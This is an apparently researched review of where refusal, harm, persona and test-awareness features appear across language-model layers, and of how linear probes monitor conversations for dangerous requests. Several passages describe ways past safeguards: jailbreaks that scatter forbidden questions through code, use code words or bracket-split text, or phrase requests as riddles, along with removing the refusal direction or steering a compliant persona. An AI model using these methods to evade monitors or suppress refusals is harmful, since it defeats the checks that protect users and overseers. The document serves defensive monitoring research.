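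Zheng and colleagues ran a more direct test with Lngram, removing a layer to see whether the table made up for it. A 23-layer model with the table averaged 52.1% on five benchmarks, compared with 51.5% for a 24-layer model without it. The smaller model did worse on two of the five, MMLU and PIQA (a test of everyday physical reasoning). The MMLU result means little, because all their models scored between 23% and 26% on a test where guessing gives 25%. More importantly, they didn't train a 23-layer model without the table. Removing one of 24 layers may barely lower the average, in which case the table had almost nothing to make up for. In their own CKA analysis, the gain was two to three layers in the middle of the stack, well below the seven that Cheng and colleagues' comparison suggests.

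Engram's benefits haven't appeared in every replication either. Yang and colleagues trained their own version at two sizes. It lowered a 340-million-parameter transformer's perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) on Wikipedia articles from 23.19 to 22.29, but a 1-billion-parameter transformer's perplexity was 15.60 with Engram and 15.57 without it. They usually put tables in layers 10 and 12, so their version may not have been as early in the network as Cheng and colleagues recommend.

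The evidence least favourable to Engram comes from image generation. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, added Engram to a model that generates images one token at a time. Every version with Engram produced slightly worse images than a plain model of the same size, even though a table of local patterns should be useful for small patches of sky or fur that recur across many pictures.

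Wang and colleagues then switched off the tables in a trained model. Its FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, rose from 4.89 to 115. A new model trained with a table of fixed random numbers had an FID only 0.10 worse than one with a learned table, so the learned contents contributed little. Switching off the tables damaged image quality so much because the rest of the model had adapted to having some input from them.

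The 29–44% result for the 27B model comes from the same kind of test, so it may also exaggerate how much the tables store. Training a language model with a frozen random table would show how much of the performance drop came from missing facts.

The comparison with images has limits, though. To keep the total size equal, Wang and colleagues made the rest of the model narrower, which reduced the computation per token, whereas Cheng and colleagues took parameters only from experts that were mostly idle. Images also have no equivalent of facts such as who wrote an obscure novel, which can't be worked out from anything else in the input. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash loses such facts even when its tables are only slightly damaged, and it loses more of them when the subject is less well known. Merely adapting to some extra input would not explain that pattern.

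## At what depth refusal and other safety-relevant features are found

A lookup table can store "Princess of Wales" because the phrase means much the same in every text, but whether a request is harmful depends far more on context. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill my neighbour's dog?" begin with the same words, and a chat model should answer only the first. To tell them apart, the model has to combine words from the whole request, so harm should become readable in later layers than a word's identity or a line's length. Research on refusal mostly fits this expectation, but findings differ on which layers matter.

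Much of this research builds on work by Arditi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that a single direction in the residual stream strongly influences whether a chat model refuses. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, describe the method. A researcher runs the model on harmful and harmless prompts, averages the vectors for each set, and takes the difference:

$$r_l = \frac{\mu_l^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_l^{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_l^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_l^{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

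Here $\mu_l$ is the average vector after layer $l$, at a token that follows the user's instruction. Removing this direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, so the models use the information along it. But the formula gives a direction at every layer, so it doesn't show at which layer refusal happens.

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues (2024) examined how the vectors for different requests vary inside the model. They identified a small group of adjacent middle layers that are crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones, and called these "safety layers".

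### Different methods, different layers

Newer studies point to several other places. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training to find where the training is stored. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a similarity analysis to compare the vectors for harmful and harmless prompts at each layer. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) tested how a compliant persona weakens refusal.

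| Study | Model | Layers in total | Method | Layers named | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B | 32, 32, 28 | similarity of harmful and harmless prompts | alike in the earliest layers, different from the middle on | no layer numbers given |
| Zong and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28 | copying safety-trained MLP weights | 8–11 | 32–43% |
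| Zong and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | copying safety-trained MLP weights | 8–11 | 28–38% |
| Chua and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | similarity of the harm and refusal directions | highest near 12, close to zero at 27 | 41%, 88% |
| Zhong and Li | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | adding and removing a persona direction | 20 | 66% |
| Zhong and Li | Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | adding and removing a persona direction | 20–22 | 75–82% |
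| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32 | logit lens at the first generated token | 30–32 | 94–100% |

Yang and colleagues number layers from one, while the other studies number them from zero, or appear to. None of these studies locates refusal in the first fifth of a model's layers.

The answers differ so much partly because a model takes several steps to get from a harmful word to a refusal, and these steps can happen at different depths. Yang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests with as few changes as possible, for example by replacing "firearms" with "tools" in "Teach children how to access and use firearms". The whole difference between these two requests is already in the embedding of the last word, before any layer has run. The model still has to combine that word with the rest of the sentence, carry the result to the position where the reply begins, and turn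 it into a refusal.

The methods also test different things. Similarity measures test where information is readable, adding or removing a direction tests where it affects behaviour, and copying weights shows where training stored the difference between a model that refuses and one that doesn't. A safety-trained MLP at layer 9 could write a signal that becomes a refusal only at layer 25, in which case the three methods could give different layers and all be correct.

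### Why harmful and harmless prompts look alike at first

Zhang and colleagues drew 500 pairs of ordinary prompts and 500 pairs that each combined an ordinary prompt with a malicious one. At every layer, they calculated the average cosine similarity between the last-token vectors of the two prompts in a pair. In the earliest layers, both kinds of pair were about equally similar. From the middle layers on, the vectors for malicious prompts quickly diverged from those for ordinary ones, and then the gap levelled off. All three models showed this pattern, which supports the idea of safety layers.

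Zhang and colleagues conclude that the lower layers can't identify malicious content. Their measurement doesn't establish this, partly because they took it at the last token. Google DeepMind found, in an experiment with shortened prompts, that early layers mostly process nearby tokens. If the harmful word is twenty tokens back, little information about it may have reached the last token yet, even though it is readable at its own position.

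Cosine similarity is also a blunt measure. Suppose that harm adds a component at right angles to the rest of the vector, with $\varepsilon$ times its length. The similarity to the original vector is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}} \approx 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the similarity is 0.995, which would be hard to distinguish from 1 on a graph. A linear probe could still separate the two groups perfectly if little else varied along that direction. Subtracting the average vector first, as Google DeepMind's team did, would make the comparison more sensitive.

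The result still suggests that at the last token, just before the model starts its reply, a large difference between harmful and harmless requests appears only around the middle layers. Whether that difference represents harm or the coming refusal is a separate question.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it, or represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used such cases to separate the model's encoding of harmfulness from its encoding of refusal.

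Chat models receive each request inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word. These tokens contain nothing about the request, but removing them made models refuse harmful requests much less often. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the template. The model can use the entire request at either position.

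The vectors group requests by harm at the end of the instruction and by the model's behaviour at the end of the template. Harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to other harmful requests at the first position, but closer to accepted harmless requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens, and only the last token of the instruction grouped requests by harm.

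Each position gives a different direction, and in Llama 2 the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one to a harmless request makes a model refuse, so refusal alone can't show that they represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, the model answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

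If the refusal direction represented harm, it should have pushed the answer towards "Certainly" both times. Instead, it seems to make negative replies more likely. A commenter on the write-up by Zhao and colleagues objected that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal, since a model that refused would decline to answer. The researchers accepted that the direction may work more shallowly, by raising the probability of words that models use when they refuse.

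The similarity analysis by Zhang and colleagues used vectors from the end of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found that requests group by how the model responds. The gap that opens in the middle layers may therefore reflect refusal forming after the model has already detected harm at another position. A second result from Zhang and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way. They trained probes on clearly malicious and clearly harmless prompts, then tested them on harmless prompts of a kind that models often refuse by mistake. The probes classified most of these as malicious, which could mean that the model misjudges the prompts or only that it is about to refuse them.

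The two directions also differ more at some depths than at others. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that they were most similar around layer 12 (41% of the way through the stack). Their similarity dropped through the late layers, and by layer 27 (88%) they were nearly perpendicular. Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar pattern. So a probe in the middle of the stack may fail to distinguish recognition from refusal, even if it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones very well. Any single similarity figure, such as 0.1, also depends on the layer where researchers measure it.

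Chua and colleagues then looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. At layer 27, one kind of successful jailbreak left the harm signal high and the refusal signal low, much as Zhao and colleagues had seen. Another kind left the harm signal low and the refusal signal high, but the model still complied, so a high score along the refusal direction doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse.

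They also averaged the vectors over the first 32 tokens of each reply. The harm signal reappeared in these averages, strongly for some attacks and moderately for others, including in cases where the prompt had not produced it. In those cases, the model did not represent the request as harmful but did represent its own reply as harmful while writing it. For this feature, the choice of token can matter as much as the choice of layer.

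Harm may not be a single feature. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. The write-up *harmfulness directions in olmo* likewise reports that categories of harm don't converge on one direction, although they share some structure. An average depth for "harm" could therefore hide differences in depth between categories such as fraud and violence.

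### Where safety training changes the weights

Zhao and colleagues also report that models keep their internal representation of harm after further training teaches them to accept harmful requests. If so, the weights that make a model refuse could be partly separate from those that recognise harm. The transplants by Zong and colleagues isolate what safety training added, so they target the weights behind refusal.

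They used two pairs of models with identical architectures, one based on Qwen and one on Llama 3.1 8B. In each pair, only one model had gone through the safety training. They copied some of the safety-trained model's weights into the other model, and the table shows how many prompts it then refused. They tested only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other one answered, so copying every weight would produce a refusal each time. The groups of layers include both attention and MLP weights.

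| Weights copied | Qwen pair, 100 prompts | Llama pair, 30 TwinPrompt prompts | Llama pair, 30 AdvBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First half | 24 | 18 | 10 |
| Second half | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All attention weights | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 21 | 17 |

The advantage of MLPs over attention is large in both pairs. But in the Qwen pair, copying the MLPs also led the model to refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for attention.

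The results for depth are less consistent. In the Qwen pair, the second half of the stack transferred more refusals than the first half, but the first five, middle five and last five layers did equally well. In the Llama pair, nearly all the refusals came from the first half.

Zong and colleagues base their claim about layers 8 to 11 on a finer test. They divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added one block at a time, always choosing the block that produced the most refusals. They added layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches, which covered two model pairs and three sets of prompts.

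That agreement is weaker than it sounds. On one set of prompts, SGXSTest, five of the seven blocks in the Qwen pair tied with three refusals each, and no block in the Llama pair produced any, so a tie-breaking rule that counted other kinds of safe answer decided the order. On the other prompt sets, layers 8 to 11 came first in the Llama pair with one or two refusals out of 30. The best evidence is the larger test on the Qwen pair, where layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals out of 100, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23 and 8 for layers 4 to 7. Refusals therefore show a small peak about a third of the way through the stack.

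After the first block, the order of selection depended on both the model and the prompts. The second block chosen was layers 16 to 19 or 20 to 23 in the Qwen pair. In the Llama pair, it was layers 12 to 15, 24 to 27 or 4 to 7, depending on the prompts. In the larger test, the highest score was 64 refusals, reached with six of the seven blocks. Adding the last block, layers 0 to 3, lowered the score to 61. On one of the smaller sets, adding the same block lowered the score from 24 to 19 out of 30.

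These drops may come partly from mismatched parts, as with deleted or swapped layers, because a hybrid's safety-trained MLPs receive input from attention weights that didn't have the same training. The drops therefore don't show that the early layers work against refusal. The two models have 28 and 32 layers, which is too similar to tell whether the peak follows the layer number or the relative depth.

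### The first word of a reasoning model

The claim that late layers suppress refusal comes from a study by Yang and colleagues that is mainly about token position. They gave each token a single score to track refusal over the course of a reply. For each layer, they took a refusal direction from an ordinary chat model of the same family and measured how far the reasoning model's vector lay along it, then averaged the results over all layers. The reasoning models scored roughly like their chat counterparts while processing harmful prompts, but the score fell sharply at the first token they generated. Because the score combines all layers, it gives no information about depth.

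The evidence about depth comes from the logit lens. At the start of the reply, words such as "Okay" and "Alright" rose to the top of the predictions in the last three layers, while words that usually open a refusal, such as "Sorry", fell. At layer 31, "Okay" had a probability of 64% and "Alright" 21%. These layer numbers fit only one of the models tested, the 32-layer one based on Llama.

The same thing happened when the model went on to refuse. The last layers therefore suppress refusal only as the opening word, which is unsurprising in a model trained to begin by reasoning. In one of the models, the refusal score also dropped on harmless prompts.

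The opening word influences what follows. When Yang and colleagues forced the reply to start with "Safety", the share of harmful answers fell from 37% to 4% in the Llama-based model and from 49% to 20% in a Qwen-based one. Late layers can affect refusal in this way because each word they produce becomes input for the next pass, but that doesn't mean the model determines whether to refuse in those layers.

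### Persona

Chat models also represent traits of the character they are playing, such as hostility or patience, and these can affect refusal. Zhong and Li extracted a direction for a compliant persona by comparing vectors from prompts that asked for compliance and prompts that asked for the opposite. They added it to the residual stream at layer 20 and tested the models on 313 harmful requests.

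In Llama 3.1 8B, refusals fell from 97% to 2%, but 56% of the replies were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, so compliance rose by much less than refusals fell. The persona direction is only weakly opposed to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen2.5 7B.

To find where the persona takes effect, Zhong and Li removed its direction again at a single layer. The table shows the share of requests refused.

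| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| and removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| and removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| and removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| and removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| and a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li conclude that persona acts as a gate in a narrow band of late layers, after the model has computed the refusal signal. The experiment's design partly produces this result. Removing the direction at layer 18 can't undo the persona's effect, because the persona isn't added until layer 20. Removing it at layer 20 undoes the addition immediately, so refusals should return to normal.

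The rows for layers 22 and 24 are more informative because they show how quickly later layers respond to an added persona. By layer 24, removing the direction recovered only about half of Llama's refusals, so the layers in between must already have used it. To find where a persona normally arises, researchers could vary the layer where they add it, or give the model a persona in the prompt and remove the direction at different depths.

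Zhong and Li's second argument is that adding the refusal direction at layer 14 didn't restore refusals, while adding it at layer 22 partly did, raising the refusal rate to 43% in Llama. They call layer 14 early, but it is 47% of the way through Llama and 54% of the way through Qwen. When the direction was added there, one automatic judge rated 98% of Llama's replies unsafe, while another detected almost nothing harmful in them. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding the direction at layer 14 may cause a separate kind of failure, so this result is weak evidence about where the persona acts.

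### Deception and awareness of being tested

Deception and a model's awareness that it is being tested may not be found at the same depths as refusal. Both are harder to locate because researchers can't define them by sorting prompts into two groups.

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, so a feature that separates lies from honest mistakes has to draw on the model's knowledge of the fact. In Hochman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B needed the first 18% of its layers, on average, to process a name, and further layers to move the answer to the end of the prompt. A feature that makes this distinction is therefore unlikely to be complete at that position within the first fifth of the layers. If the prompt tells the model to lie, though, the instruction is readable almost at once, and a probe trained on such prompts may do well in early layers by detecting the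 instruction.

Awareness of being tested raises the same problem. A model might infer it from the word "benchmark" or from multiple-choice formatting, which early layers could detect. It might also infer it from an implausible scenario, such as a company leaving its passwords in an email to a new assistant, but recognizing the implausibility requires combining many details. A layer sweep that mixes these cases would produce one average depth for two different computations. A better test of whether the model recognizes implausible scenarios would hold the wording fixed and change only what makes the scenario implausible.

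### What the first fifth of the stack contributes

Some harmful requests also need more early processing than others before a model can recognise them as harmful. A question about a poison may name it only by a chemical term that the tokenizer splits into several pieces. The model has to join the pieces and then recall that the substance is poisonous. In Llama 2, the joining alone takes until 9% of the way through its layers for two pieces and 22% for six. A request that contains the word "bomb" needs neither step. Harm should therefore become detectable at different depths for different requests, and an average over a benchmark would hide this. Sorting prompts by how much recall they require would be a simple way to check.

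Early layers also supply the words that lead models to refuse harmless requests. Earlier studies reviewed by Zhang and colleagues attribute these refusals to models focusing too much on particular alarming words. When Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 3 8B, harmless prompts containing such words produced both "sure" and "unfortunately" among the top words, while clearly malicious prompts produced words like "sorry". In the question about killing a Python process, the word "kill" is available from the start, but the model has to add the context that its object is a computer program. If the later layers give that context too little weight, the model refuses to answer.

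For the same reason, a probe that seems to detect harm in the first few layers may only be detecting vocabulary. *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that a high AUROC on familiar kinds of prompt is often misleading, because linear directions can pick up superficial cues in wording or structure. Testing the probe on harmful and harmless requests that use the same alarming words would show how much of its score comes from vocabulary alone.

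## Monitoring a model by reading its layers

A probe used as a safety monitor takes little extra compute because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both built probes to check real users' conversations for dangerous requests. Studies that compare layers find the best ones for probes well above the first fifth of the stack. Early layers finish first, but probing them saves little compute because a probe on the deployed model adds almost none at any depth.

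### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates the classifiers' training examples from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. The first version used separate classifiers for the user's prompt and the model's reply. Attackers got past it by scattering the pieces of a forbidden question through a code file, or by having the model reply in harmless-sounding code words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates the prompt and reply together, and uses a linear probe to limit the computation required.

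The probe gives each token a score:

$$z_t = w^\top \psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the model's activations from every layer at token $t$, joined end to end, and $w$ and $b$ are learned weights. A score above zero means the exchange is, by the probe's estimate, more likely harmful than harmless.

Single tokens give noisy scores, so during training the probe averages the last 16:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

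If "kill" in a question about a Python process scores 10 and the 15 tokens before it score −2 each, the average is −1.25, so the exchange still counts as harmless. Instructions for making a weapon should keep the score high for many tokens in a row. In deployment, the probe uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

Another difficulty is that each training label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score each token using only the text so far. Two exchanges might open with the same innocent chemistry question, but only one might go on to discuss weapons. If all tokens counted equally, training would push the probe towards an uncertain score on the shared opening. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead weight each token's loss in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$, so tokens that already look harmful count most. Rating the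 opening as harmless then adds little to the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best.

### Which layers to read

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained this probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract dangerous information. They set its threshold so it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. When the probe read all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. It did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as a larger one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Probes that read fewer layers did consistently worse.

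This is a good reason to read many layers, but the comparison varied the number of layers, not their depth, so it doesn't show what early layers contribute. Requests probably become recognisable at different depths, so a probe that reads every layer may miss fewer of them. Alternatively, the extra layers may just give the probe several noisy readings of the same signal to average.

*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) shows more clearly how a probe's performance depends on the layer it reads. The probe judges complete records of what an AI agent did with its tools, using activations from Qwen3-4B, a separate model that processes each record only for monitoring. The paper reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. For the harmful class, F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught. A perfect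 score is 100. On validation data, macro-F1 rose through the early layers, peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 of 36 (61% of the way through) and ended at 79.0 at the last layer.

Combining layers also helped on the test data, where a readout that selected features from many layers scored 86.2, compared with 80.7 for the probe on layer 22 alone. When Jiao and Anderson restricted this readout to the first 22 layers, it still scored 85.3, so the top 14 layers added less than one point.

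In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset with many prompts written to get around safeguards. They tried six layers in each of several Llama models. The table gives the linear probe's validation F1 for two of these models, with relative depth calculated as if layers were numbered from one.

| Llama 3.2 3B, layer | F1 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer | F1 |
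|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (29%) | 95.0 | 10 (31%) | 96.0 |
| 10 (36%) | 95.2 | 12 (38%) | 96.4 |
| 12 (43%) | 95.5 | 16 (50%) | 96.1 |
| 16 (57%) | 95.1 | 20 (63%) | 95.8 |
| 20 (71%) | 94.5 | 24 (75%) | 95.2 |
| 24 (86%) | 94.2 | 30 (94%) | 94.9 |

Across the layers tested, the score varies by less than 1.5 points in both models. On the separate test set, the linear probe in the 8B model did best at layer 10, the earliest layer tried. A slightly earlier layer might have done just as well, but neither sweep included the first fifth of the layers.

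In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) did include the earliest layers when selecting a layer. The selection used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmful and harmless requests contain the same alarming words. For each of four models, Tsatsos compared all layers eight times, leaving out a different group of prompts each time. The next table shows the median and range of the eight chosen layers, numbered from zero.

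| Model | Layers in total | Median choice | Relative depth | Range of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 28 | 18 | 68% | 17–27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 17 | 56% | 12–23 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 40 | 85% | 27–45 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 43 | 69% | 29–47 |

The earliest layer chosen in any model was layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, 41% of the way through. The eight rounds for each model share most of their prompts, so they aren't independent, but an early layer never performed best. The wide ranges suggest that many layers from the middle upwards work about equally well.

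### How to combine the tokens

A monitor's designer also has to choose how to turn thousands of token scores into one decision, and this choice can matter more than the choice of layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They all read the same middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash but differ in how they process and combine the tokens.

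The hardest cases were prompts of up to a million tokens, in which a short harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code. The table shows how often three of the probes and a prompted language model made mistakes.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
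| Attention probe, highest average over any ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% |

A 50-token harmful request barely changes an average over a million tokens. Taking the highest running average fixes that, but a long harmless prompt then has many chances to set off a false alarm. The attention probe in the third row learns which tokens to weight most in each ten-token window and avoids both problems fairly well.

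Anthropic's probe also uses a running average, but the linear probes in this table were trained on plain averages, without the weighted loss, so their false alarms don't predict how Anthropic's probe would behave.

Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts, which worked but made training 22 times as expensive. Part of the expense is storing activations, which takes more space the more layers are saved. In Llama 3.1 8B, one layer's activations take up about 8 gigabytes per million tokens at 16-bit precision, and all 32 layers take up about 262. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoid this storage by recomputing the activations during training.

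### The probe as a first stage

In Anthropic's full system, the probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The final score combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining the probe with the classifier works well because they make different mistakes. Their scores on attempted jailbreaks were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

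Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the system on real traffic during December 2025 in a "shadow deployment", a trial alongside the existing service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges that the probe escalated. In about 198,000 attempts to break the system, attackers found one serious weakness, and no single method worked on all eight test questions.

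The original Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.38% of traffic. The final system refused less, but the probe doesn't explain the whole improvement, because two intermediate versions without a probe refused even less, 0.036% and 0.038%. The probe mainly reduced computation. The final system needs about one fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that examines every exchange. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% computation, down from 23.7% for the original.

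Kramár and colleagues found a similar benefit from using two stages. They sent the 8% of prompts for which their probe's output was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide.

### What reading early would save

A linear probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, so a probe on all of them needs

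$$2 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \approx 262{,}000$$

operations per token. The model itself needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 16 billion. The probe therefore adds about 0.0016%. Restricting it to the first six layers would reduce its work to 49,000 operations, but the saving would be about one part in 75,000 of what the model does anyway.

Larger probes also take little computing time. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters to read the final layer of the same model. The probe ran in under a millisecond, while generating a reply typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds.

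A monitor could also save computation by stopping the main model as soon as an early layer looks suspicious, a form of early exit. If a system abandons a share $f$ of prompts at relative depth $r$, it saves

$$f\,(1 - r)$$

of the computation for processing prompts. With $f$ at 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's system flags traffic, and $r$ at 19%, this comes to 0.04%. Harmless prompts have to pass through the remaining layers anyway. A probe on the final layer can also stop the model before it writes a reply, so the early exit saves only the rest of one pass over the prompt.

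Reading an early layer could even increase the compute needed for monitoring. In a two-stage system, the second classifier uses nearly all of that compute. If a less accurate early-layer probe had to escalate 11% of traffic instead of 5.5% to catch the same attacks, monitoring would take almost twice as much compute.

A separate monitor model, by contrast, runs only to produce the activations that the probe reads. Jiao and Anderson's monitor can therefore discard everything above layer 22, which should save 14/36, or 39%, of its computation. Stopping at layer 7, within the first fifth, would save 81%. But accuracy was still rising in the early layers, so stopping there would probably make the monitor miss more harmful behaviour or raise more false alarms. Whether the extra saving is worthwhile depends on how much computation a second stage would need.

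A third design takes less compute when it uses later layers. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a June 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, describes a monitor that shares most of its layers with the main model and has its own retrained copy of the last few. The added compute comes from the layers after the split, so in a 32-layer model, splitting after layer 31 adds one layer, while splitting after layer 6 adds 26. Retraining a single layer worked about as well as a separate classifier that uses a quarter as much compute as the main model, and retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement. The researchers focused on the last layers because their linear probes had worked well up to the end of the stack.

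### Vocabulary or meaning?

Some evidence supports the objection that probes detect only vocabulary. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts relied on trigger words and on phrasing typical of instructions. Simple classifiers that only counted words did about as well, and both kinds failed on new types of prompt. A keyword filter could replace such a probe and wouldn't need access to the model's activations.

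Tsatsos tested this objection by training probes and text-only classifiers on the same XSTest prompts. On prompt types left out of training, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. Since safe and unsafe requests in XSTest contain the same alarming words, the probes must have detected more than those words.

Their advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 there and the text-only classifier 0.64. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was only 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes flagged the following shares of prompts:

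| Type of prompt | Share flagged, across the four models |
|---|---|
| Toxic | 59–81% |
| Harmless but alarming | 29–42% |
| Ordinary instructions | 0–3% |

So the probes respond partly to harm and partly to whether a prompt sounds harmful. A company that refused every flagged request would turn away about a third of the harmless ones that sound dangerous. Changing the threshold would not easily fix this, because a threshold that caught 90% of harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. However, OR-Bench's labels come from automatic moderation, so some of its "harmless" prompts may be debatable.

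Oldfield and colleagues saw a similar drop when they applied their probes to ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. Only 33% of the linear probe's flags matched the dataset's labels. They attribute the drop mainly to different definitions of harm. For example, their more complex probes flagged a request for a love story in which the girl dies, which ToxicChat treats as acceptable.

Better training data can reduce the problem. Tsatsos trained on only 450 prompts. Kramár and colleagues included many harmless security questions in their training data, such as requests to explain how a past data breach happened. On new questions of this kind, their chosen probe raised false alarms 7% of the time, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

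Jiao and Anderson provide the best evidence that activations can contain more than vocabulary. They used pairs of agent records with identical messages and identical final actions. The records differed only in the description of the tool the agent used, which lacked some information in the unsafe record. Using one direction in the activations, they could pick out the unsafe record in up to 98% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the same information from the description of an unused tool had almost no effect, so the direction wasn't just detecting missing text. Three models built to flag unsafe content did no better than chance on these pairs when judged by their own outputs.

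The vocabulary objection is probably most serious for early layers, because few layers have yet added context to a word like "kill". The layers Tsatsos selected fit this expectation, since individual words are a poor guide on XSTest and the best layers were always in the middle or later. Measuring false alarms on OR-Bench at every layer would test this more directly.

Some false alarms from a first-stage probe are acceptable, because the second stage can clear them. Missed attacks are worse, because they never reach the second classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of an attacker who asks for "winter's breath", made from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The riddle describes hydrochloric acid without alarming words. A probe on an early layer would have little to detect, because the model has to decode the riddle first.

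### What early layers can monitor well

Early layers are better suited to monitoring properties that depend on a few neighbouring tokens. The clearest example is a model's failure to join the pieces of a word, which Busigin and Pinter's probe could predict at layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, 9% of the way through the model. Such a probe could support a harm monitor. If a model hasn't joined the pieces of an unusually split chemical name, later layers may not represent the substance clearly, and a low score from the harm probe would be weaker evidence that the exchange is harmless. The system could then send the exchange to the second classifier, which processes the text independently.

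This might help against attackers who break up words on purpose. In one attack on the original Constitutional Classifiers, the attacker told the model to put a pair of brackets between every two characters of its reply. An ordinary text filter could catch that, but an early probe would be more useful for less obvious splits, where what matters is whether the model has recognised the word. Nobody has tested this combination.

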